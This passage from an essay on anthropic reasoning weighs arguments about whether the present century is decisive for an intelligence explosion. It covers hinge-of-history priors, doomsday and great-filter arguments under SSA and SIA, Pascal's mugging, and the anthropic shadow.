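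That concession removes most of the original improbability. If we spread the 10% evenly over a hundred centuries, ours gets 0.1%, compared with about 10⁻¹⁴ under a uniform prior. MacAskill still thinks some later century within the next few thousand years is a better candidate than ours, but this is a much smaller disagreement.

An intelligence explosion provides another reason to expect an early hinge. If nearly all the minds in a large flourishing future are digital, somebody has to invent digital minds first. Suppose 10¹² biological people ever live, followed by 10²⁰ digital minds. The invention then has to come within the lifetimes of the 10¹² biological people, however many digital minds follow. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere among those people, the chance that it comes during the lives of the eight billion alive now is about 0.8%. A uniform prior over all the minds would put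 nearly all the probability on the invention coming after digital minds already exist, which is impossible.

This concerns only when the invention happens. The invention might not settle the future, and people alive at the time might be unable to steer it. Those doubts are serious, but the evidence for them has to come from studying the technology, because counting future minds doesn't provide any.

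Being among the first 10¹¹ of 10²⁴ people is still surprising, but the doomsday argument is based on that same fact. MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA), which he says neutralises the doomsday argument, so he can't use our earliness as a separate reason to doubt that we live at the hinge of history.

### Front-loaded priors

A front-loaded prior gives more probability to early periods than to later ones. In a footnote, MacAskill discusses a proposal of this kind by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on a Jeffreys prior. In one simple version, a decisive event has the same unknown chance of happening in every period. If it has not happened in the first n periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(2n + 2).

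The result depends on what counts as a period. About 14 groups of eight billion people lived before the present generation, so if each group is a period, the chance of the event in our generation is one in 30. If each period is a century and our species is 2,000 centuries old, the chance this century is about one in 4,000. This supports MacAskill's objection that Ord's proposal is highly sensitive to the reference class. MacAskill also objects that the proposal would have predicted that the most influential people lived in the past. Under the simple version, someone at the beginning would have put the chance of the event at 85% within the first 14 groups and 99% within the first 2,000 centuries.

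His complaint that the proposal treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful" is less persuasive. When a person lives has little to do with how funny she is, but it can limit her influence, because early events can prevent later ones. If humanity dies out, or a machine permanently locks in its values, nobody born afterwards can make the decisive choice.

MacAskill agrees that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but he would treat the reasons for this as evidence rather than build them into the prior. The final probability is the same either way, provided the reasons are counted once and at full strength. The exact figures of one in 30 and one in 4,000 are not very reliable, but someone who takes either kind of prior seriously can't arrive at a probability close to one in a million trillion. Even a 1% chance that the one-in-4,000 figure is right gives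 this century a probability of at least one in 400,000.

### Whether later people will know better

MacAskill also argues against the hinge hypothesis without using a prior. He says people have become more influential over time, mostly because they know more, and that their knowledge will keep growing. So the people we could pass our resources to will probably be more influential than we are.

His main example is a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, had no idea how long the future might be, and thought slavery was natural. If he had wanted to do good, we would prefer that he had left his money to us. The comparison with 1970 is less clear, but nobody had developed the idea of nuclear winter then, and population ethics was not yet a serious field. We are also very ignorant. We don't know how AI will develop, for example, and we have no good theory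 of how to value tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

This doesn't mean people should save forever. MacAskill expects learning to slow down eventually, and each delay leaves less of the future to improve.

Mogensen points out that if influence has risen throughout history, we are more influential than everybody before us. Under SSA, that should itself have a low prior, because at least 100 billion people have lived so far and the chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most one in 100,000. He adds that MacAskill mostly compares us with earlier people and offers little evidence that those people were more influential than their own predecessors.

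It is also odd to call us more influential than people whose actions shaped everything we can do. Mogensen thinks the claim can be true only because the definition excludes investment, and he finds that exclusion unclear. Spending time to recruit more altruists counts as investment, yet spreading lasting values through a religion seems to count as direct spending. If we adopted the natural solution and called any spending for the sake of the distant future an investment, people who care most about the distant future would always be investing, and there would be no question about whether to invest.

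His remaining criticism concerns ignorance. MacAskill says that the expected value in his definition uses our own probabilities, even for people in the past. Judged by our probabilities, the European's ignorance and moral errors don't reduce how much good he *could* have done. They only make him less likely to choose the best option. To fix this, Mogensen suggests asking what the European would have chosen if he had tried to do the most good, and then judging that choice by our own beliefs.

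The repair seems to save the example. The boundary between spending and investing is still a difficulty, but a different weakness matters more for forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Later people can use their greater knowledge only if there is still something left to decide, and there won't be if machines settle the future this century. MacAskill treats this risk separately, as a reason to discount the future, and leaves it out of his measure of influence. His argument from growing knowledge therefore can't show whether such an event is coming, and someone who expects one soon can accept the argument and still prefer to act now.

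### How unimportance becomes evidence for extinction

*Doomsday rings twice* starts from the same presumption against our own importance but concludes that it raises the probability that humanity will die out soon. This is because we will turn out to have been extraordinarily important if humanity survives, but much less unusual if it dies out soon.

Mogensen ranks people by the most consequential action available to them. For each action, he considers how much it might change the total value of human history, for better or worse, and weights each possible change by its probability given the person's evidence. Somebody who could greatly reduce the risk of extinction is therefore important even if she does nothing, or tries and fails.

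The argument has four premises, with round numbers that he chose for simplicity.

1. SSA is correct, and the reference class is everyone who ever lives.
2. We live in the time of perils, when people have an unusual ability to raise or lower the risk of extinction.
3. Ten billion people live in that period, all of them at least as important as we are. Nobody else is, whether or not humanity survives.
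4. Humanity either dies out in that period, after 100 billion people in all, or survives, in which case 100 trillion people live.

A random person has a 10% chance of being this important if humanity dies out, and a 0.01% chance if it survives. Being this important is therefore evidence for extinction, with a Bayes factor of 1,000. If you were 95% confident that humanity would survive, your confidence should fall to about 1.9%.

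If 10²⁰ machine minds follow a takeover and count as observers, important people make up as small a share of all observers as they would in a large flourishing future. The argument then favours extinction without successors over both outcomes, as the argument from birth rank does.

Mogensen doesn't think we have to accept the conclusion, because we can reject the second premise instead. If people today have little power over the long run, surviving would no longer make us so unusual. MacAskill draws a similar lesson from the same presumption. How much probability we should shift to extinction, and how much to our being unimportant, depends on how strong our evidence of influence is.

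### Why SIA doesn't cancel the argument

Many philosophers reject the doomsday argument because the self-indication assumption (SIA) cancels it. Mogensen argues instead that it fails because you already know you occupy a place in space and time that holds exactly one observer whether the future is short or long. Given that knowledge, he says, your birth rank is no evidence about how long the future will be, but your importance still is.

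SIA would cancel this argument too if you knew only that you were important, but you also know your birth rank. Ten billion people live in the time of perils in both futures, so importance alone would give the two equal weight.

Suppose that before looking at any history, you thought the time of perils was equally likely to fall anywhere in the human sequence. A history of 100 billion people contains ten successive groups of ten billion, so the chance that the perils fall in your group is one in ten. In a history of 100 trillion people, the chance is one in 10,000. Each future contains one person with your birth rank, so under SIA your birth rank favours neither future. Learning that the perils fall in your group then favours the short future by a factor of 1,000. Someone who relies on SSA alone would multiply this by another 1,000 for their birth rank, giving a factor of one million.

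The assumption most open to doubt in this calculation is that the time of perils could fall anywhere in history. Dangerous technologies presumably arrive when people have learned enough to build them, and the number of people who live afterwards can't affect that date. Humanity also becomes harder to wipe out if it survives and spreads to other planets. The time of perils may therefore come within the first 100 billion births even in a very long history. In that case, the chance that it falls in your group is one in ten whether or not humanity survives, so your importance is not evidence of extinction.

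You don't have to be sure of this to avoid most of the shift. The table assumes SIA and a 95% prior probability of survival. It covers different levels of confidence that the perils come within the first 100 billion births, however long history lasts. The alternative is that they could fall anywhere in history.

| Confidence that the perils come early | Bayes factor for extinction | Probability of survival |
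|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 66% |
| 50% | 2 | 90% |
| 100% | 1 | 95% |

A defender could answer that we know of only one civilisation and others may face their worst dangers much later. That is possible, but the argument needs near certainty that they do, because even 10% confidence in early perils would reduce the factor from 1,000 to 10.

Assuming a larger future doesn't make the probability tiny again, because with 10% confidence in early perils, the factor can't exceed ten however many people would live if humanity survived. A forecaster who was 99% confident of flourishing would end up at about 91%, whether flourishing meant 10¹⁴ people or 10²⁰.

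## Whether evidence can overcome an astronomically small prior

MacAskill's low prior for living at a decisive time closely resembles a leverage penalty, a prior that falls in proportion to the number of people one could affect. The economist Robin Hanson suggested the penalty in response to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. The puzzle involves far larger numbers than any forecast of an intelligence explosion, which makes it a good test of when evidence can overcome a very small prior.

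### Pascal's mugging and the leverage penalty

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, returns to a puzzle he invented in 2007. A stranger who claims to run our world as a computer simulation asks you for five dollars. In return, he offers to save a googolplex (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) of simulated people. You don't believe him, but if you multiply that many lives by any ordinary small probability, paying still looks like an extraordinary bargain.

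A common way of setting priors, which halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra binary digit needed to describe it, doesn't solve this. A hypothesis that takes 332 digits to describe gets a prior of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is small enough to offset stakes of 10¹⁰⁰ lives. But it takes only a few more digits to describe a googolplex, so the stakes can grow much faster than the prior shrinks. Some other hypothesis always has even higher stakes, and the total expected value never settles on a finite number.

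Hanson answers that very few people can ever control the fate of a great many others. In Yudkowsky's version, up to ten people can share responsibility for an event, and up to ten such events can decide a person's fate. At most 100 people then decide what happens to any one person, so the average person decides for at most 100. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 100/N chance of deciding the fate of N people.

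If we ignore the constant, the prior is 1/N. Evidence with a Bayes factor of B raises it to about B/N, as long as B is much smaller than N. The expected number of lives saved is then B/N multiplied by N, or B, so it depends only on the strength of the evidence and not on the size of the promise. If the stranger tears a hole in the sky, and you consider that billion-to-one evidence, you should treat your five dollars as saving about a billion lives.

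With no evidence, B is 1, and the offer still saves one life in expectation for five dollars. Yudkowsky jokes that you could bargain the price down to a penny for a smaller number of lives. He therefore combines the leverage penalty with a complexity penalty, which should also keep the total expected value finite.

### The person who cannot be persuaded

Yudkowsky's "Muggle", named after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books, gives the stranger's promise a probability of one in a googolplex and refuses to pay even after the sky opens. No experience could change her mind, because the probability that a rearrangement of her neurons has produced a false experience is always greater than one in a googolplex.

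She also works as a physicist. A colleague discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. But the equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. She rejects the equations because they would give people on Earth today too much influence.

Under Hanson's penalty, the expected value of paying the stranger depends on the evidence, so evidence can change what she should do. It can't make her believe the stranger, because no human could gather enough to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. If her prior fell as 1/N² instead, the expected number of lives saved would be B/N. For a googolplex people, that is practically zero whatever she sees, so no observation could persuade her to pay.

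Yudkowsky is uneasy about someone who pays while still almost certain that the money will do no good. If he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong, because people with sensible priors should almost never give a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then find ten-billion-to-one evidence for it.

The stranger replies that nobody is reliable enough to judge a googolplex of claims and make only one mistake. Yudkowsky agrees, but says this can't justify raising the probability of every strange claim, because the probabilities of incompatible claims would then add up to more than one. For example, a pack of cards has about 10⁶⁸ possible orders, and they can't all have a one-in-a-million chance. He presents his solution as provisional and expects others to find problems with it.

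### Counting evidence in bits

The numbers in forecasts of an intelligence explosion are much smaller than a googolplex. The evidence needed to overcome them can be measured in bits. One bit doubles the odds (a Bayes factor of 2), and twenty bits multiply them by about a million. If you toss a coin twenty times and write down the results, you come to believe in a sequence that had a one-in-a-million chance beforehand.

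| Claim | Prior probability | Bits needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| You are among the million most influential of 10¹⁴ people | 10⁻⁸ | 27 |
| You are among the million most influential of 10²⁴ people | 10⁻¹⁸ | 60 |
| The fate of 10⁵⁰ people depends on you, under the leverage penalty | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 166 |
| A shuffled pack is in one particular order | 10⁻⁶⁸ | 226 |

Reading out the order of a shuffled deck of cards takes about a minute and provides 226 bits of evidence, 60 more than needed to overcome a prior of 10⁻⁵⁰.

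This still works if you misread one pack in a hundred and your mistakes are equally likely to produce any order. The chance of reporting this particular order by mistake is about 10⁻⁷⁰, whereas if the pack is in that order, you report it 99% of the time. The Bayes factor is therefore about 10⁷⁰, and you should end up about 99% confident. A mistake is much more likely than the prior probability of this order, but mistakes are spread over so many possible orders that hardly any of them produce this one.

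Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to our place in history. He supposes that if an intelligence explosion goes well, the reachable universe could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. Under the leverage penalty, the prior probability that the roughly 10¹¹ people who have lived on Earth are responsible for all of it is about 10⁻⁶⁸, roughly the probability of dealing a shuffled pack of cards in a particular order. But only about 10¹¹ of those centuries contain experiences like ours, so having such experiences is strong enough evidence to overcome the prior, unless many simulated people have them too.

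To conclude that you are also one of perhaps 10,000 people, out of 10¹¹, who make a major contribution to preventing catastrophe, you need only another 23 bits of evidence. As with MacAskill's prior, most of the improbability comes from living so early.

### When mistakes favour the conclusion

Evidence can overcome the tiny prior for a particular order of a pack of cards because mistakes would rarely produce the right order by chance. For some other claims, mistakes are much more likely to lead to the claimed conclusion.

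Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 10⁻²⁰, and a test for it gives a false positive one time in a thousand. Even if the test always detects the hypothesis when it is true, a positive result has a Bayes factor of only 1,000. That raises the probability to 10⁻¹⁷, which is still negligible. Reaching even odds would take about 66 bits of evidence, and the test provides about 10.

More tests help only if they fail for different reasons. Seven independent tests with the same error rate would have a combined factor of 10²¹, enough to raise the probability to about 91%. But if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a single flaw makes all seven give false positives, the combined factor can't exceed 1,000. Experts who agree about the future of AI may have learned from the same few books and share their mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

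MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, uses this limit to argue against the idea that we live at a decisive time. He supposes that people in one of the past hundred centuries would have had seemingly strong evidence that their own time was the most influential. He considers this conservative, given the founding of the major religions, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars. Such evidence then has a Bayes factor of at most 100, which raises a prior of one in 100,000 only to one in 1,000. If people in ten of those centuries would have had such evidence, the factor falls to 10.

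In the later chapter, MacAskill compares the evidence with a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Under reasonable assumptions, such a trial has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. Raising a prior of one in 100 million to one in ten would require a factor of about 10 million. He doubts that arguments about superintelligence are nearly that strong, because they are informal and mostly not based on data, trends or well-understood mechanisms.

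He also suspects bias, including his own. People who want the world to do more to prevent extinction have a motive to find the risk high. The 2019 version adds that people have often exaggerated the dangers of new technologies, such as trains and bicycles.

### Which case the evidence about AI resembles

The evidence that we live early in history is like the pack of cards. Leaving simulations aside, hardly anyone mistakenly believes that they live on Earth before machines do most of the thinking. The evidence that our time is decisive is more like the unreliable test, because people in many periods have had reason to believe this about their own time.

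Yudkowsky objects to dismissing people as deluded for thinking they are important. By the same reasoning, he says, we should think we are deluded about living on Earth, which is an even rarer position. His comparison overlooks error rates, since people have often been wrong about the importance of their own time but not about which planet they live on. He is more convincing when he complains about critics who accept a one-in-a-million prior without question and then find reasons to doubt all the evidence against it.

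The false-positive limit also matters much less if the prior accounts for how early we live. In the previous section, spreading a 10% chance of an early decisive period over a hundred centuries gave our century a prior of 0.1%. A Bayes factor of 100 raises that to about 9%, and a factor of 10 raises it to about 1%. With a uniform prior of 10⁻¹⁴, a factor of 100 raises the probability only to 10⁻¹². So MacAskill's doubts about our reasoning rule out a substantial probability only when he combines them with a very low prior.

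Some possible evidence would also be much harder to get wrong than a general sense of living in important times. Suppose civilisation lasts a million centuries and machines take over most scientific research for the first time in one of them. Under a uniform prior, the chance that this happens in our century is one in a million. But if it did, people could observe it directly, and nobody during the Reformation could have made the same observation by mistake. People who observed it might still be wrong to think that it settles the future.

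### Evidence of acceleration in late 2026

The evidence so far shows AI speeding up AI research, but not by enough for the process to sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration self-sustaining if it needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power for training. They calculate that this would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI performance, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate the actual figure at around 9% since the launch of coding agents. They say it has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But their calculation is rough, and they want AI companies to publish more direct measures, such as the share of technical advances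 produced by AI. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) adds that rapid progress isn't enough to show that a process is self-amplifying, since more computing power or human effort can also speed up progress. A self-amplifying process can begin before anyone notices it speeding up.

This is direct evidence about whether AI progress is becoming self-reinforcing, and therefore about how soon an intelligence explosion might begin. It also partly addresses MacAskill's complaint about informal arguments, because researchers can now estimate one step of the argument from data.

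We can infer less from this evidence about how far an explosion would go. In Burtsev's model, self-amplification can stop when further improvements become too difficult, and a new scientific approach might later restart it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI systems might get much better at AI research without improving as much at other useful work.

We can learn almost nothing from the evidence about whether an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe or flourishing, whether the outcome would be permanent, or whether anyone alive today could influence it. This limits how much the evidence can support the claim that AI makes our century decisive. Suppose you gave an intelligence explosion this century a 20% chance, then became certain that one was coming but learned nothing else. Your probability that AI makes our century decisive would rise by a factor of five. Raising it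 further would require evidence about what happens after the explosion begins.

### Whether concern about AI is a Pascal's mugging

Critics sometimes call concern about AI a Pascal's mugging, meaning that it uses enormous stakes to make a negligible probability seem important. Yudkowsky regrets inventing the term because people now apply it to any high-stakes appeal, whether or not the probability is low. He designed the puzzle for stakes such as a googolplex, and even a future the size of the known universe is far too small to cause the same problem. He says the quintillion (10¹⁸) days of happiness that the mugger offers in Bostrom's version are also too few, because he would give a random stranger less than a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of having the power to provide them.

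People who worry about AI usually put the probability of catastrophe at several percent or more. Their estimates may be much too high, but critics need evidence about AI to show that. A 5% chance of human extinction would mean 400 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive now, without counting any future minds.

The charge is more reasonable against someone who thinks her work has a tiny chance of preventing catastrophe and justifies it only by the 10²⁰ minds that might exist later. Even then, the work may be worthwhile despite its small individual effect. A single aircraft inspection is very unlikely to prevent a crash, but airlines have good reason to pay for inspections because together they prevent many crashes.

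## What an empty sky and our own survival can show

Besides birth rank, people use other facts about our position to forecast how an intelligence explosion will end, such as that we see no other civilisations and that nothing has sterilised the Earth in nearly four billion years. Some people take the empty sky as a sign that civilisations like ours rarely last. Others argue that our survival is weaker evidence about past dangers than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been sterilised.

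### The great filter

Hanson (1998) argues in *The Great Filter* that because the space near us seems dead, any given lifeless planet must have an astronomically small chance of producing a civilisation that spreads through the universe. Humanity appears to have a reasonable chance of spreading in this way. If lifeless planets often produced civilisations with the same chance, some would have spread already and we would see the results.

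The great filter is whatever makes that chance so small. It might be the origin of life, the evolution of intelligence, or something that stops civilisations at our stage from spreading into space. Hanson notes that the standard accounts in biology, astronomy, physics and social science imply a much smaller filter than we observe, so at least one of them must be wrong.

How worried we should be depends on how much of the filter is still ahead. In *Beware future filters*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson calculates that if even a tenth of the filter, measured in orders of magnitude, lies ahead, we have less than a 1% chance of starting a visible wave of colonisation. For instance, if one planet in 10²² starts such a wave, the filter spans 22 orders of magnitude, and a tenth of that is 2.2, which leaves us a chance of about 0.6%. Hanson allows that we might survive without starting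 a wave, by permanently stopping every would-be coloniser from leaving.

### Why SIA puts the filter ahead of us

Hanson had rejected the doomsday argument and adopted SIA, which cancels it. He then learned that SIA leads to a different doomsday argument, which Katja Grace developed in 2010. Her post *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* compares three equally likely worlds with three planets each. One planet in each world eventually colonises space. The other two planets fail before life begins in the first world, before intelligence evolves in the second, and before colonisation in the third.

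If each planet counts once for every stage it reaches, the worlds have populations of 3, 5 and 7. We know we are at the middle stage, with technology but no colonies. One planet reaches that stage in each of the first two worlds, and three reach it in the third. SIA therefore gives the third world, where the danger is still ahead, a probability of three fifths.

With realistic numbers of planets, the effect is enormous. The figures in this table are illustrative and assume 10²² planets.

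| | Chance of reaching our stage | Chance of spreading after that | Civilisations at our stage | Civilisations that spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter | 10⁻²² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Late filter | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² | 10¹² | 1 |

We should expect about one visible civilisation under either filter, so the empty sky doesn't help us choose between them. But a late filter leaves a trillion times as many civilisations in our position, so SIA multiplies its odds by a trillion. If the two filters started out equally likely, our chance of ever spreading is now about two in a trillion. Even someone who gave the late filter a prior of one in a million would end up favouring it by a million to one.

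In the ordinary doomsday argument, knowing your birth rank cancels the extra weight SIA gives to hypotheses with more observers. It doesn't cancel that weight here, because every civilisation that gets this far contains someone with your rank, and if the filter is late, there are a trillion such people. The presumptuous philosopher favoured the more crowded universe for the same reason.

SSA can lead to a similar result. Suppose 2 × 10¹¹ people live in a civilisation that ends at our stage and 10²⁰ live in one that spreads. Under the late filter, about half of all people are among the first 10¹¹ in their civilisation, compared with one in a billion under the early filter. SSA then favours the late filter by 500 million to one. But if the reference class includes only people at our stage, SSA hardly favours either filter.

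In *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) compares SIA, SSA and a third principle. She finds that they imply a greater risk of extinction than people had thought, although SSA gives different results with some parameters. She concludes that we should raise our estimate of extinction risk, as long as we are confident that one of the principles is correct. This persuaded Hanson, who wrote in *Very Bad News* on Overcoming Bias that he had drastically raised his estimate of existential risk and become much keener on building refuges.

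*SIA won't doom you*, by an early convert who soon changed his mind, objects that every argument about the filter depends on time, and that we know roughly how old the galaxy is. If evolution takes so long that civilisations everywhere are reaching our stage at about the same time, the sky would be empty because nobody has had time to spread, and a universe with a trillion such civilisations would need no filter ahead of us. This is possible, but the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang and many planets are much older, so we would still need to explain why no civilisation on those planets developed earlier.

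Another critic raised an objection in *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, then withdrew it after deciding that it rested on a misguided framing of the problem. The doomsday argument seems to follow from SIA and an empty sky, at least if civilisations have had time to spread.

### Machines that destroy their makers and then spread

A late filter might seem to support fears about AI, since an intelligence explosion is one of the few things ahead of us that could end a civilisation. *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) raised this possibility in a paper addressed to intelligence agencies. Writing for a wider audience in The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, the astronomer Michael Garrett suggests that artificial superintelligence may be so hard to survive that most life never becomes a spacefaring civilisation. Universe Today quotes his warning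 that without practical regulation, AI could threaten all technical civilisations, including ours. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) describes a filter that stops technical civilisations within a few centuries of their emergence.

Grace had already given the main reply in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. An AI that escapes human control might reorganise the reachable universe. If so, our star would have passed the entire filter, because something from Earth would be spreading visibly through space. The machines would be as easy to see as a flourishing civilisation. The empty sky is therefore evidence against both outcomes, and SIA makes that evidence much stronger.

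A commenter on *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* asks why anyone would expect an AI that had destroyed its creators to expand more readily than a civilisation that had survived. If it would not, the absence of destructive AIs from the sky is no more informative than the absence of healthy civilisations. The commenter suggests that ours may be the only civilisation close enough for its light to have reached us.

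Garrett's proposal could still work if AI destroys civilisations without leaving anything that spreads. People might use AI to design a weapon that kills everybody before machines can maintain themselves, or the machines might stay at home. But this would have to happen almost every time. If AI destroys all trillion civilisations in the late-filter example, and one in a thousand of the resulting machine populations spreads, there would be a billion visible machine civilisations.

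Grace's argument would change the figures of the forecaster who gave extinction without successors 1%, machine takeover 49%, and large and small flourishing futures 25% each. If machine takeover and the large flourishing future would both spread visibly, the factor of 10¹² practically eliminates them. If the other two outcomes keep their ratio, extinction rises to about 4% and the small flourishing future to about 96%. Her probability of catastrophe, meaning extinction or takeover, falls from 50% to about 4%.

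The ratio should probably shift toward extinction, because a late filter has to stop nearly a trillion civilisations and it is hard to believe that almost all of them would choose to stay small. The conclusion also depends on visibility, not population. The 10²⁰ machine minds in a takeover might all live around one star and go unnoticed from elsewhere, in which case the empty sky is no evidence against them.

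### Two hundred orders of magnitude

According to *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord suggested in 2018 that our uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude, which is compatible with a high chance that we are alone in the universe. If an early filter has a substantial prior probability, the silence is not very surprising, so it can't be strong evidence for a late filter.

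An invented prior shows how little we may learn from the empty sky. Suppose the chance that life begins on a planet is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from 10⁻²⁰⁰ to 1, and that life always reaches our stage once it begins. Suppose also that the universe is so vast that somebody is certain to exist somewhere, so our existence alone is no evidence about how common life is. With 10²² planets in view, there is an 89% chance that the expected number of other inhabited planets among them is less than one. If we divide the remaining 11% equally between universes where civilisations usually spread and universes with a late filter, the empty sky rules out the first group and raises the probability of a late filter only from 5.5% to 5.8%.

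Under SIA, the same prior gives almost the opposite answer. Each universe gains weight in proportion to its number of civilisations at our stage, so nearly all the weight goes to universes where life begins easily. The empty sky rules out those where civilisations spread. The resulting odds favour a late filter over a nearly lifeless universe by more than 10²¹ to 1. Ord and S. Jay Olson also argued in 2020 that SIA places the filter ahead of us.

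Uncertainty about the origin of life is therefore a reply to the filter argument only for people who reject SIA. For those who accept it, the extra weight SIA gives to crowded universes affects a forecast about our own future. Anyone who adopted SIA to escape the doomsday argument has to accept this result or find independent grounds for rejecting it.

### Aliens that travel almost as fast as their light

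An empty sky is also weaker evidence if civilisations spread very quickly. Hanson has studied fast-expanding civilisations, which he calls "grabby aliens". The faster they expand, the less warning anyone gets. Suppose one begins to expand a billion light years away. At half the speed of light, its ships reach us a billion years after the first light from its expansion. At 99% of the speed of light, they arrive only ten million years after that light, a very short time in the history of a planet.

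If the colonists take over every planet they reach, new civilisations can evolve only in places they haven't reached yet. Most of those civilisations would see an empty sky even if others were expanding elsewhere. *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* argues that AI doom could explain the silence, which is most plausible if expansion is very fast. But a flourishing civilisation could expand just as fast, so we can't infer from speed which outcome is more common.

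Fast expansion doesn't stop SIA from favouring a late filter either. If civilisations usually spread, the first ones occupy the space where later ones would have evolved, so few ever reach our stage. Many more can reach it if nearly all of them stop there. SIA favours the universe with more civilisations at our stage, whether or not we could have seen the others.

### The anthropic shadow

In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that survivors who rely on their own planet's historical record will systematically underestimate the chance of events that could end life. We couldn't observe a history containing a catastrophe that would have prevented our existence, and they called these unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow".

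In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) reconstructs their example. Each period has a one-half chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and life has a one-in-ten chance of surviving an eruption. A period can therefore pass with no eruption (probability 0.5), an eruption that life survives (0.05), or one that ends life (0.45). Survivors know that the last of these never happened, so they should expect their geological record to show eruptions in 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven, of past periods. The true chance is 5.5 times that frequency.

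Thomas shows that survivors should not multiply the frequency they observe by 5.5, because doing so ignores the evidence from their own survival. Suppose you know that life has survived eleven periods with exactly one eruption, and you want to decide whether the chance of an eruption is one in eleven or one in two. This table illustrates his argument.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Bayes factor |
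|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% | 281 for the low chance |
| Exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 9.9% | 39% | 3.9 for the high chance |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.054% | 72 for the low chance |

The anthropic shadow corresponds to the second row. Given that life survived, finding an eruption favours the higher chance. But surviving eleven periods would be extremely lucky if eruptions were that common, and this is much stronger evidence for the low chance. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the low chance by 72 to 1, the same factor you would get from seeing one head in eleven tosses of a coin of unknown bias.

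Thomas spells out the coin comparison by imagining a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads. Its owner tosses the coin many times, counts the heads, and notices that the dog never barked. Once he knows the number of heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Similarly, once you know how many eruptions there were, learning that none was fatal gives you no further evidence about how often eruptions occur.

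### Whether the survivor has special evidence

Defenders of the shadow can reply that an eruption can't prevent the coin-tosser from existing. Thomas answers by comparing two observers, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where nobody faces extinction. Both know the full history of eruptions on Earth. Unlike Jack, Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. But the only relevant difference in what they know is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Neither fact is evidence about how often volcanoes erupt, so if Jill should trust the observed frequency, Jack should too.

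The shadow seems plausible partly because it resembles familiar sampling errors. If you fish with a net that has six-inch holes and catch only large fish, you learn little about how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas points out that this assumes the size of the holes has nothing to do with which fish are in the pond. If somebody had designed the net to catch every fish, the large holes would be good evidence that there were no small ones.

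Similarly, if you seek out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives tell you little about the diet. But if you had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, you would have good evidence that it is healthy. Our survival is like the second case, because it is much more probable if catastrophes are rare.

Thomas finds the same mistake in two attempts to correct for the shadow. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark considered events that would destroy every planet in a region of space. They said survival alone can't rule out such events happening every thousand years, so they relied on the Earth's late formation instead. This gave them an average interval between events of at least 2.5 billion years, with 95% confidence. Thomas says the ordinary calculation from survival is legitimate, and it gives 4.5 billion years.

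Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used our species' 200,000 years of survival to estimate the natural risk of human extinction. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the annual risk is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000. They worried that our survival would not be evidence about the risk if a species needed 200,000 years to produce anyone able to study its past. Thomas replies that in that case, finding that we are human observers is evidence that humanity survived that long.

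Thomas's argument relies on his principle about matching known chances. Trammell, a researcher at Stanford, shows that SSA and SIA also count survival as evidence of safety. In a discussion of Thomas's paper, he imagines a world that lasts at most two years. The risk of destruction at the end of the first year is equally likely to be 50% or 10%, so the chance of reaching the second year is 50% under the higher risk and 90% under the lower. If you find yourself in the second year, the probability of the higher risk falls from one half to 5/14, or about 36%, under both SSA and SIA.

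If the world can last for a third year, the two rules no longer agree exactly. For someone in the second year, the probability that the higher risk is the true one is about 40% under SSA and still 36% under SIA. Trammell attributes the difference to the doomsday argument, because SSA gives less weight to worlds where a third year adds more observers. Under both rules, surviving the first year still makes the higher risk less likely. Avoiding that update would require a rule that first draws a date and then chooses only among worlds with observers on that date, and Trammell doesn't think anyone endorses such a rule.

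### Where a shadow can remain

A very large universe and a narrow reference class can restore the effect. Suppose there are countless planets like ours, and your reference class contains only people who can read the geological record after eleven periods. Everyone in that class lives on a surviving planet, whether eruptions are common or rare. Under SSA, the first row of the table then provides no evidence, and the second favours the high chance by 3.9 to 1. Under SIA, the first row counts as evidence again, because 281 times as many planets survive if eruptions are rare.

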